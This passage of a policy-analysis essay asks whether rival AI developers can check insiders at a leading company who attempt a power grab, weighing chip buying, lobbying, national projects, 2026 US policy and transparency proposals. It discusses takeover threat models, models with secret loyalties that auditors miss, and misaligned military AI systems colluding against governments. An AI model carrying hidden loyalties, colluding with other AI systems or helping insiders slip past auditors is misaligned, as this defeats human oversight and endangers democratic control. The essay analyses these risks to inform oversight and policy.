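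But Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies. A short pause to fix a specific danger would have a better chance than an open-ended agreement to develop AI slowly.

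The threat of an antitrust lawsuit probably wouldn't stop anyone during a coup. The law matters more beforehand, when companies decide whether their security teams can share warnings or agree on who would alert the government.

### Whether cooperation would weaken scrutiny

Coordination could make rivals a better check. If the leading company agreed to slow down, a lead of a few months would remain a small gap in capability. Regular contact might also make executives less afraid of each other, and so less tempted to seize power first. To verify a pause, companies would need to know how their competitors were using their chips, and the same information could expose a secret project.

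A pause without good verification could make a power grab easier. If every other developer stopped for four months while one secretly continued at normal speed, the cheater would gain four months of progress on the others. At nine times normal speed, it would gain three years' worth. Insiders planning a power grab would therefore have reason to support a pause and then break it.

Shared institutions could also make the companies' failures more alike, which would remove much of the benefit of having several rivals. If the companies all relied on one standards body to look for secret loyalties, they would all miss whatever it missed. A body with more access than any rival might find much more, but insiders would then have only one set of auditors to deceive.

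Cooperation might also make companies reluctant to accuse each other. An executive who has spent a year building a standards body with a competitor may prefer to raise suspicions privately, which would give plotters time. De Bruin's work on armed forces suggests that whether commanders meet matters less than whether they have a reason to resist. If the same is true of AI companies, safety talks are less worrying than agreements to share profits or combine projects, because those agreements could make a competitor's success worth protecting.

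The companies asking for coordination probably have mixed motives. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks that many of their safety concerns are genuine, but that the companies are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors (Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Good rules could address both the safety concerns and the commercial ones. A standards body could require its members to report suspected misuse by each other's leaders to the government, and leave them free to publish the evidence if the government did not act. It would also help if some capable developers stayed outside the body, since they would have no partnership to protect.

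## How a leader or a government could remove the rivals

The leading company or a government could also push out near-peer rivals. Davidson and colleagues argue that a company with a large enough lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotaging them. A government could go further by merging the developers into one national project or deciding who may use the strongest models.

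### Buying up chips

The company with the best model can charge more for it, spend the revenue on chips and use them to build a better model. If competitors can't match that spending, a lead of a few months could become a lasting advantage in computing power.

Revenue can grow fast enough to matter. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing by Harris and Cho with advice for Congress, reports that Anthropic's annual revenue, estimated from recent sales, rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to over $47 billion in May.

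Chips accumulate more slowly. Suppose the leader owns 20% of the world's AI chips, and the world's total doubles every year. The table shows how much of the total the leader would own if it bought different shares of the new chips.

| Share of new chips the leader buys | Share owned after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 29% | 35% | 43% |
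| 80% | 38% | 50% | 65% |

Even a company that bought four fifths of all new chips would need a year to own half of all chips. A burst of AI progress lasting four months would be over before then, and rivals would still have their old chips. So buying up chips would work best for a company that started long before it was far ahead.

Chip makers also have good reasons to keep several customers. A company that bought 80% of Nvidia's output could demand lower prices, and Nvidia would lose most of its sales if that company later switched to its own chips. Google designs its own chips and wouldn't have to sell them to a competitor that was trying to exclude it. Buying chips mainly to keep them from others might break antitrust law, though a court case could take years.

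The leader's investors might refuse to pay for chips it didn't need. Its rivals' investors could fund competing orders, but they might stop if they came to believe that the leader would win anyway.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the leader could get around some of these obstacles by having superintelligent AI design better chips. The leader would still need a factory to make them, and the few factories that can make the most advanced chips have other customers.

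### Lobbying and sabotage

A leader could ask the government to restrict its competitors. Davidson and colleagues think national security might be a plausible justification, particularly during a war or cold war. The rules would have to hurt competitors more than the leader, and officials would have to accept them despite the competitors' objections.

A rule can hurt the companies behind the leader without naming them. If a security standard cost every developer $500 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $47 billion would spend about 1% of it on compliance, but one with revenue of $400 million couldn't afford to comply. A ban on publishing weights would prevent new open-weight competitors without affecting developers that already keep their weights private.

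Technology executives can change American policy quickly. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for an order on reviewing new models, then cancelled the event after an overnight campaign by people including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. The version Trump signed in June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*.

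Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied for weaker rules, not for rules against their competitors. Their success suggests that a leader that sought rules to exclude its rivals would face strong opposition, at least while those rivals are rich and well connected. Smaller developers may not have the same access. The White House finalised its review framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the big companies that have read the framework, since the preview largely left out open-source developers.

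Davidson and colleagues also consider sabotage of rival projects. They call it risky and think it more likely if the government supported it or nobody could trace it. Rivals' security would make sabotage harder, and a failed attempt could backfire by giving rivals solid evidence of wrongdoing to take to the authorities.

### A national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project for AI, named after the American government's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Davidson and colleagues cite the call as one reason to expect fewer frontier developers. They think a government might centralise AI development to keep powerful systems from terrorists and rival states, or to pool computing power. The centralised project, they think, could gain a lead of many years.

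Pooling chips probably wouldn't be enough for a lead that long. Suppose five American companies with equal numbers of chips merged, so that the new project could train a model with five times as much computing power as any of them could alone. A foreign developer that had been level with the five, and couldn't get more chips, would have to wait until training needed only a fifth as much computing power. If the requirement falls threefold a year, that would take

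ln 5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years.

If it falls sixfold, it would take about 11 months. To get many years ahead, the project would also need to keep its methods secret, speed up its research, or find some other way to prevent the foreign developer from catching up.

Exclusive contracts are a milder form of centralisation, in which a government buys AI from only one company or pays a company to work only for the state. The US Defense Department has instead made agreements with several companies. Harris and Cho report that it gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. By May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems.

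A government that starts with several suppliers could still end up depending on one if switching became too difficult. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes federal contract terms, in force since 19 October, that cover moving data out of a language model system and planning for the end of the contract. These terms should make it a little easier for agencies to change suppliers, but they apply only to some purchases.

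### How the US government used its power over Anthropic

Anthropic wasn't among the eight companies. During contract negotiations, it had asked the Defense Department not to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. After a long dispute, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk and said no military contractor could do any business with it.

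The lost contract was worth less than 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time. Hegseth's instruction to contractors was much more threatening, because Anthropic's cloud providers include Google, which also supplies the military. If those providers had followed the instruction literally, Anthropic might have lost the chips it needs to stay at the frontier.

Harris and Cho report that in August a federal judge struck down the instruction and one of the department's two supply-chain designations, partly because they violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. In September an appeals court upheld the other designation, so the department can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. Anthropic is still a near-peer rival, but its AI can't easily run part of the armed forces or give generals a second opinion.

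A government order also briefly cut off Anthropic's customers from two of its models. On 12 June, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

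The government lifted the restriction 18 days later. If another company's insiders had tried to seize power during that time, defenders would have lacked one of the best models available. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and there is no sign that a competitor was behind the order. But insiders with enough influence over the government could ask for a similar order against a rival, and 18 days might be long enough for those insiders to seize power.

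### US policy by December 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary system for reviewing the strongest models. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

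A 30-day review makes little difference at today's rate of progress. If progress were nine times as fast, the same delay would put outsiders behind insiders by a further nine months of progress at today's rate. But at least some officials would have seen the model, which might make it harder for insiders to keep its abilities secret.

The choice of trusted partners also matters, because it determines which defenders get the best AI. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models* reports that the company announced about 150 more on the day of the order, after working closely with the government for several weeks. Giving these organisations access could protect a lot of important software, but a parliament or newspaper that wanted to investigate a leading company might not be on the list.

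On 4 October Trump announced a new office, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that the office answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the office won't be a research laboratory.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the office adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the office didn't discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting. Clayton has since said that the office is considering mandatory incident reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). The charter warns against overregulation that could stifle competition, according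 to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

At the start of December 2026, the United States still had several private frontier developers under mostly voluntary supervision, and no national project. The office's recommendations aren't due until February 2027. Clayton has called AI a national security issue and said that "the risk of not being first is high". A future administration could use the same reasons to argue for a single project.

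### Fewer rivals but more supervision

Insiders at a state-backed company would have fewer competitors to fear, and fewer outsiders could audit their systems. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that a single project wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so insiders could more easily keep those systems to themselves.

But the state would probably watch these insiders more closely. A government that pays for a project and guards its buildings can put its own staff inside, demand records and dismiss executives.

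Suppose rivals have a 41% chance of stopping a power grab, as in the earlier four-step example, and officials have a separate 30% chance. Then suppose state backing cuts the rivals' chance to 5% but raises the officials' chance to 55%.

| Arrangement | Chance that rivals or officials stop the attempt | Chance if the officials are part of the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Several private companies | 59% | 41% |
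| One state-backed company | 57% | 5% |

With these invented figures, the two arrangements are almost equally safe as long as the officials are honest. If they join the plot, the state-backed company is far more dangerous, because almost nobody else can stop it.

Officials might also be more likely to join a power grab if there were only one AI project. Forethought expects a single project to have closer ties to the government than each of several projects would, partly because there is only one president to deal with them all. The project would gain access to more of the state's other resources too. It would then have much of the legitimacy and infrastructure that Dario Amodei thinks AI companies lack.

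### Whether foreign developers would still be a check

If a leader or a government removed the other American developers, the nearest competitors would be Chinese. All eight developers in the August comparison of scores were from the United States or China.

Chinese developers might find it hard to keep up with American ones because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says both parties in the Congress elected in November would probably support stronger controls. Stronger controls would limit what the Chinese government could do with AI, but they would also make Chinese developers a weaker check on insiders at an American company.

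China might respond to an American national project by creating its own. Forethought suggests that this could leave the American lead unchanged or even shrink it, if China were better at centralising. China might also try harder to steal model weights or to slow the American project, perhaps by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

A foreign government could be better than a rival company at noticing a plot, because it has spies. Davidson and colleagues think major powers will probably have some insiders in each other's top AI projects. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, which would give it more access to frontier models than the US government has. But intelligence agencies don't like to reveal how they know things, and American officials would be slow to believe a Chinese warning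 about an American company.

A foreign state also has an army, but attacking a nuclear power to stop a coup could be worse than the coup. The state could more safely publish evidence of the plot or offer its own AI to people resisting it.

The Chinese government's willingness to help resist a power grab in the United States would depend on its own interests. Davidson and colleagues argue that coup leaders in the country with the best AI might eventually control the rest of the world, so other governments would have a strong motive to prevent that. They would have much less reason to restore American democracy. If the new American rulers promised to leave China alone, the Chinese government might accept. Davidson and colleagues mention that states could make non-interference treaties, which might let each country's rulers use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

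America's allies would have more reason to care about its constitution, but they rely heavily on American models. The order of 12 June cut them off too, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Conner points out that in October it was still unclear whether the unpublished review framework would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. So an ally that wanted to help in a crisis would need to have a strong model and enough chips on its own territory beforehand. For now, that model would probably have to be open-weight, and so months behind the best models.

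## What it costs to keep rivals close

Close competition limits what any one company's insiders can do, but it also leaves every company less time to make its AI safe. A developer with a seven-week lead can spend about that long testing a model before a competitor that doesn't wait catches up. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says learning to build a mind smarter than ours that shares our values will obviously take more than three months, and probably more than a year.

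The lead that buys time for safety work is also the lead that can turn into a large capability gap. Suppose rivals can act as a check only if they are within a year's progress of the leader. If the leader is moving at nine times normal speed, its lead can then be no longer than

12 months ÷ 9 ≈ 1.3 months, or about 40 days.

The leader can't pause on its own for longer than its lead without losing its place. At the normal speed of progress, rivals could be a year behind and still be close enough to check its power. When progress is fast, they would have to be closer, so the conflict between safety and a balance of power is much worse.

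Having several frontier companies also spreads dangerous abilities. Each company has model weights that someone could steal. Each also decides who may use its models and what the models refuse to do, so a person who wants help with a weapon can go to the least careful company. Kokotajlo thinks the world could mostly manage misuse by terrorists and other weak actors, except perhaps with biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence.

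### Whether a single project would be safer

Davidson and Hadshar weighed these drawbacks for Forethought in December 2024. They asked whether Western countries, which in practice mostly means the United States, should have only one frontier AI project. Their best guess was that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They called this conclusion very uncertain and published it as a rough research note, which contains arguments but no measurements.

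A merger would end racing between the merged companies. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to help less than it seems, because teams inside one project might still compete and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can also make companies safer by giving them reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. That last incentive would do little about secret loyalties, which customers can't see.

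How a merger of American AI developers would affect the race with China is harder to predict. A bigger lead would let the United States go more slowly at the most dangerous stage, so speeding up early could allow a longer pause later. Pooling American chips would help build that lead, unless China pooled its own. But a single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and politicians who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it hard to order a pause.

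A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend, and the government would help defend them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it had enough staff and buildings, it could also offer them more ways in than several small projects. Suppose spies would have a 30% chance of stealing the weights of one big project. With three separate companies, each would have to limit its own risk to about 11% to keep the chance of at least one theft at 30%, if the thefts were independent. Davidson and Hadshar think the US government could secure several projects well enough, but say they aren't experts.

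The effect on power is clearer. A government could make a single project imitate competition, for instance by having it let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. It could also restrict the project's political lobbying and media investments. But companies with competitors have to sell good AI, whereas a monopoly would do so only as long as the policy lasted. Forethought had seen no plan that looked nearly strong enough to stop such a project from ignoring the restrictions once it became very powerful.

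Davidson and Hadshar say they could be wrong if, for example, only a single project could protect its model weights from theft, regulation failed to slow the race between companies, or China didn't speed up much. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, at less than 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate could reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for a slower race. They think having one project or several matters less than how well either arrangement is run.

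### Another company, another chance of disaster

Probably the best reply came from a reader who compared building advanced AI to drawing balls from an urn. Some of the balls are misaligned systems, and drawing just one of those could cause a catastrophe. If so, it is safer to draw as few balls as possible, even if nobody is racing.

Let m be the chance that a project builds a misaligned system that tries to take control, and suppose the projects' chances are independent. With n projects, the chance that at least one of them does so is

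1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If m is 5%, this comes to 5% for one project, 14% for three and 23% for five.

However, if several companies exist, the others' AI might stop the misaligned system. Call the chance of this d. With one project there is no other AI to help, so the risk of catastrophe is simply m. With two projects it is

m² + 2m(1 − m)(1 − d),

because either both systems are misaligned, or one is and the other fails to stop it. This equals m when d is exactly one half, whatever the value of m. The table shows the risk of catastrophe when m is 5%.

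| Projects | If the others never stop a misaligned system | If they stop it half the time | If they stop it nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 11.3% | 2.3% |

So the reader's argument does depend on attack being easier than defence. If defenders win more often than not, two projects are safer than one. Going from two to five raises the risk again in the table's example, because five companies are assumed to be no better at defence than two.

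There are good reasons to think attack might be easier than defense. People die easily and give in to threats, and an engineered disease has to get past its defenders only once. Scher expects superintelligent AI to bring about 100 years of technological progress in five, including many very lethal technologies, and thinks AI on humanity's side would fail to defend against at least one of them. If there were 20 such technologies and defenders had an independent 95% chance of stopping each, they would stop all 20 only 36% of the time. But someone would still have to build and use each weapon, and governments could control the materials, watch the factories and develop countermeasures.

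If attack is easier than defense, close rivals are also less useful against a power grab. A rival that couldn't protect a government from the leading company's weapons could only threaten to use weapons of its own. That threat might deter executives who want to stay alive and rule, but not a terrorist or an AI system with nothing to lose.

The projects' chances of producing a misaligned system may not be independent either. Companies train AI in broadly similar ways, so if one company's system is misaligned, the others' may be too. Planned Obsolescence warns that misaligned systems in the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate against both governments. In the extreme case, where either every system is misaligned or none is, extra projects would add neither risk nor protection.

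The calculation also leaves out power grabs. Suppose having two projects instead of one cut the chance of a successful power grab by three percentage points, and that a power grab would be as bad as losing control of AI. Two projects would then be safer overall if m were 5% and defence worked at least 18% of the time.

The number of companies doesn't determine the number of draws, because a single project that trains ten models in a row draws ten times. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that companies might need a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable model. This requirement could reduce the number of draws while leaving several companies with the staff, chips and models to resist each other.

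### Making companies sell the models they use

Cotra doesn't think governments should simply try to keep several companies level. In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that a tighter race would leave less slack for safety work and would be hard to arrange precisely. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that defenders could buy the leader's best AI even if every rival's own models were far behind.

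The rule would mainly make rivals and governments better able to counter an attempted power grab. It would also help rivals notice one, because they could test the leader's newest model instead of one several months older. They could also distil that model, which would help them keep up with the leader.

An outside verifier would have to check that the models on the company's servers match those on its price list. Even then, the company could charge an absurd price, sell a version that refuses the most useful requests, or keep most of its chips for itself. If it could run 100 million AI workers and sold only 1% of that capacity, its customers would share one million workers while insiders had 99 million. One of the smaller measures Kokotajlo discusses with 80,000 Hours would help with this by requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research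 and development.

The biggest risk is the spread of dangerous models. If a model could help someone design a disease, the company would have to offer it to everyone or stop using it, even for defensive research. An exception for dangerous models would cover the ones that insiders planning a power grab would most want to keep to themselves. But a rule without exceptions could slow a burst of AI progress, because a company that couldn't safely sell a model couldn't use it to build the next one.

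Forethought mentions a narrower rule requiring the leader to sell other AI companies the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. At the ninefold yearly growth used earlier, a tenfold difference is about a year of progress. The rule would limit the capability gap directly, so if the leader were moving at nine times normal speed, it would have to sell models that were only about six weeks old.

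Someone would need to inspect the leader's training runs to know which models it had to sell. Each sale would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from, and any secret loyalty in the model would pass to the buyer.

### Training models to obey the law

Cotra also wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise. Insiders would then have a weaker AI workforce for illegal plans, so rivals would need less power to counter them, though this wouldn't bring rivals any closer or make them more willing to act. Insiders who tried to bypass the controls would also risk someone noticing.

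A verifier would have to examine the training data as well as the finished model, and check again whenever the company retrained it.

A bigger difficulty is that the law can be unclear when it matters most. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires, and an executive who gains control gradually may never break it. Insiders who had won over the legislature could change the law. If models in thousands of government offices had to decide which side was right, whoever had trained them to interpret the law would have a great deal of power.

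### Giving trusted people access

If powerful AI is too dangerous to release to the public, companies could still share it with legislators, auditors, their own boards and other trusted people, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. A board member could ask the newest model whether the company's records of its chip use made sense, and a legislator could ask how a government contract might shift power.

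Giving outsiders the same model that the company's insiders use would help them notice and counter an attempted power grab, even if a burst of progress had left rivals far behind. But the outsiders would depend on the company they were supposed to be watching, which could cut off their access in a crisis or give them a worse model. To check that the models match, an auditor would need to compare their digital fingerprints. Ideally, someone independent would also run a copy on computers that the company couldn't switch off, but that would add another set of weights to guard.

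It also matters how many people are trusted and who chooses them. A long list gives more people the chance to misuse the AI, but plotters could more easily win over everyone on a short list, especially if the plotters had helped to write it.

### Slowing everyone down

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, proposes slowing down the whole industry. Its scenario, Plan A, is presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. They ban rapid intelligence explosions and make developers publish nearly all their research, so that companies in several countries can reach comparable levels. Each side can also destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began, so that if the deal collapses, the race won't restart with far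 more computing power than before.

The slowdown would keep capability gaps small, and companies would have less reason to race because they couldn't keep their discoveries to themselves. For example, many researchers think it is safer for a model to reason in words people can read, but every company is tempted to study methods that would replace readable reasoning in case a competitor develops them first. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, a company in an open system would see whether anyone else was seriously trying to develop such methods, and would have to share any advantage it gained from its own attempt.

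The supplement separates the data centres used for research from those that serve customers. Anyone could buy computing time in the research centres and run experiments on the newest models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers. But nobody could view the weights directly, only about one megabyte of data could leave each second, and a copy of everything that left would be public. Thieves using the whole connection would need nearly four months to smuggle out ten terabytes of weights.

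Plan A would help most with keeping rivals close and helping them notice a plot. It might also make them more willing to act, because public evidence would leave less doubt about whether the plot was real, although each might wait for another to go first. It would do less to help them counter an attempt, because they would have similar AI but no police or soldiers.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* goes too far in claiming that openness "basically kills" the threat of secret loyalties, because significant parts of the training data, where an auditor would most want to look, would stay private.

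The American and Chinese governments would have to verify the deal using monitoring devices in each other's data centres. 80,000 Hours' summary of Kokotajlo's argument calls this feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Outside scientists and rival companies could also check the published records.

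In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra, who works at METR, describes how much harder it is to assess companies now. Every question for METR's risk report needed an obvious connection to misalignment, so she and her colleagues couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of a door that might be unlocked. Her two proposals would need a verifier with much better access.

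Openness would also help secret projects. The supplement's very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% if companies released only redacted reports, and 14% if researchers had to stay on site and couldn't communicate with anyone outside. Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept the highest figure because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. The weights would stay closed, which would prevent terrorists from downloading a model and removing its refusals, but would also prevent defenders from downloading one. Companies might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results.

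The leading companies would lose their most valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China in methods, though it would keep its advantage in chips. Kokotajlo tells 80,000 Hours that he and his co-authors put the chance of governments adopting something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Even if they did, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. If full openness proved impossible, he would be very happy with several independent auditors who could verify what companies told them. The public would then have to trust those auditors to be honest and competent.

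Kokotajlo also accepts that openness might not stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, and that a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still form an oligarchy. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement argues that a government that really believed in superintelligence might not leave it in private hands. If the US government took over the country's AI companies to enforce a deal with China, the result could be the single project that Davidson and Hadshar warn against.
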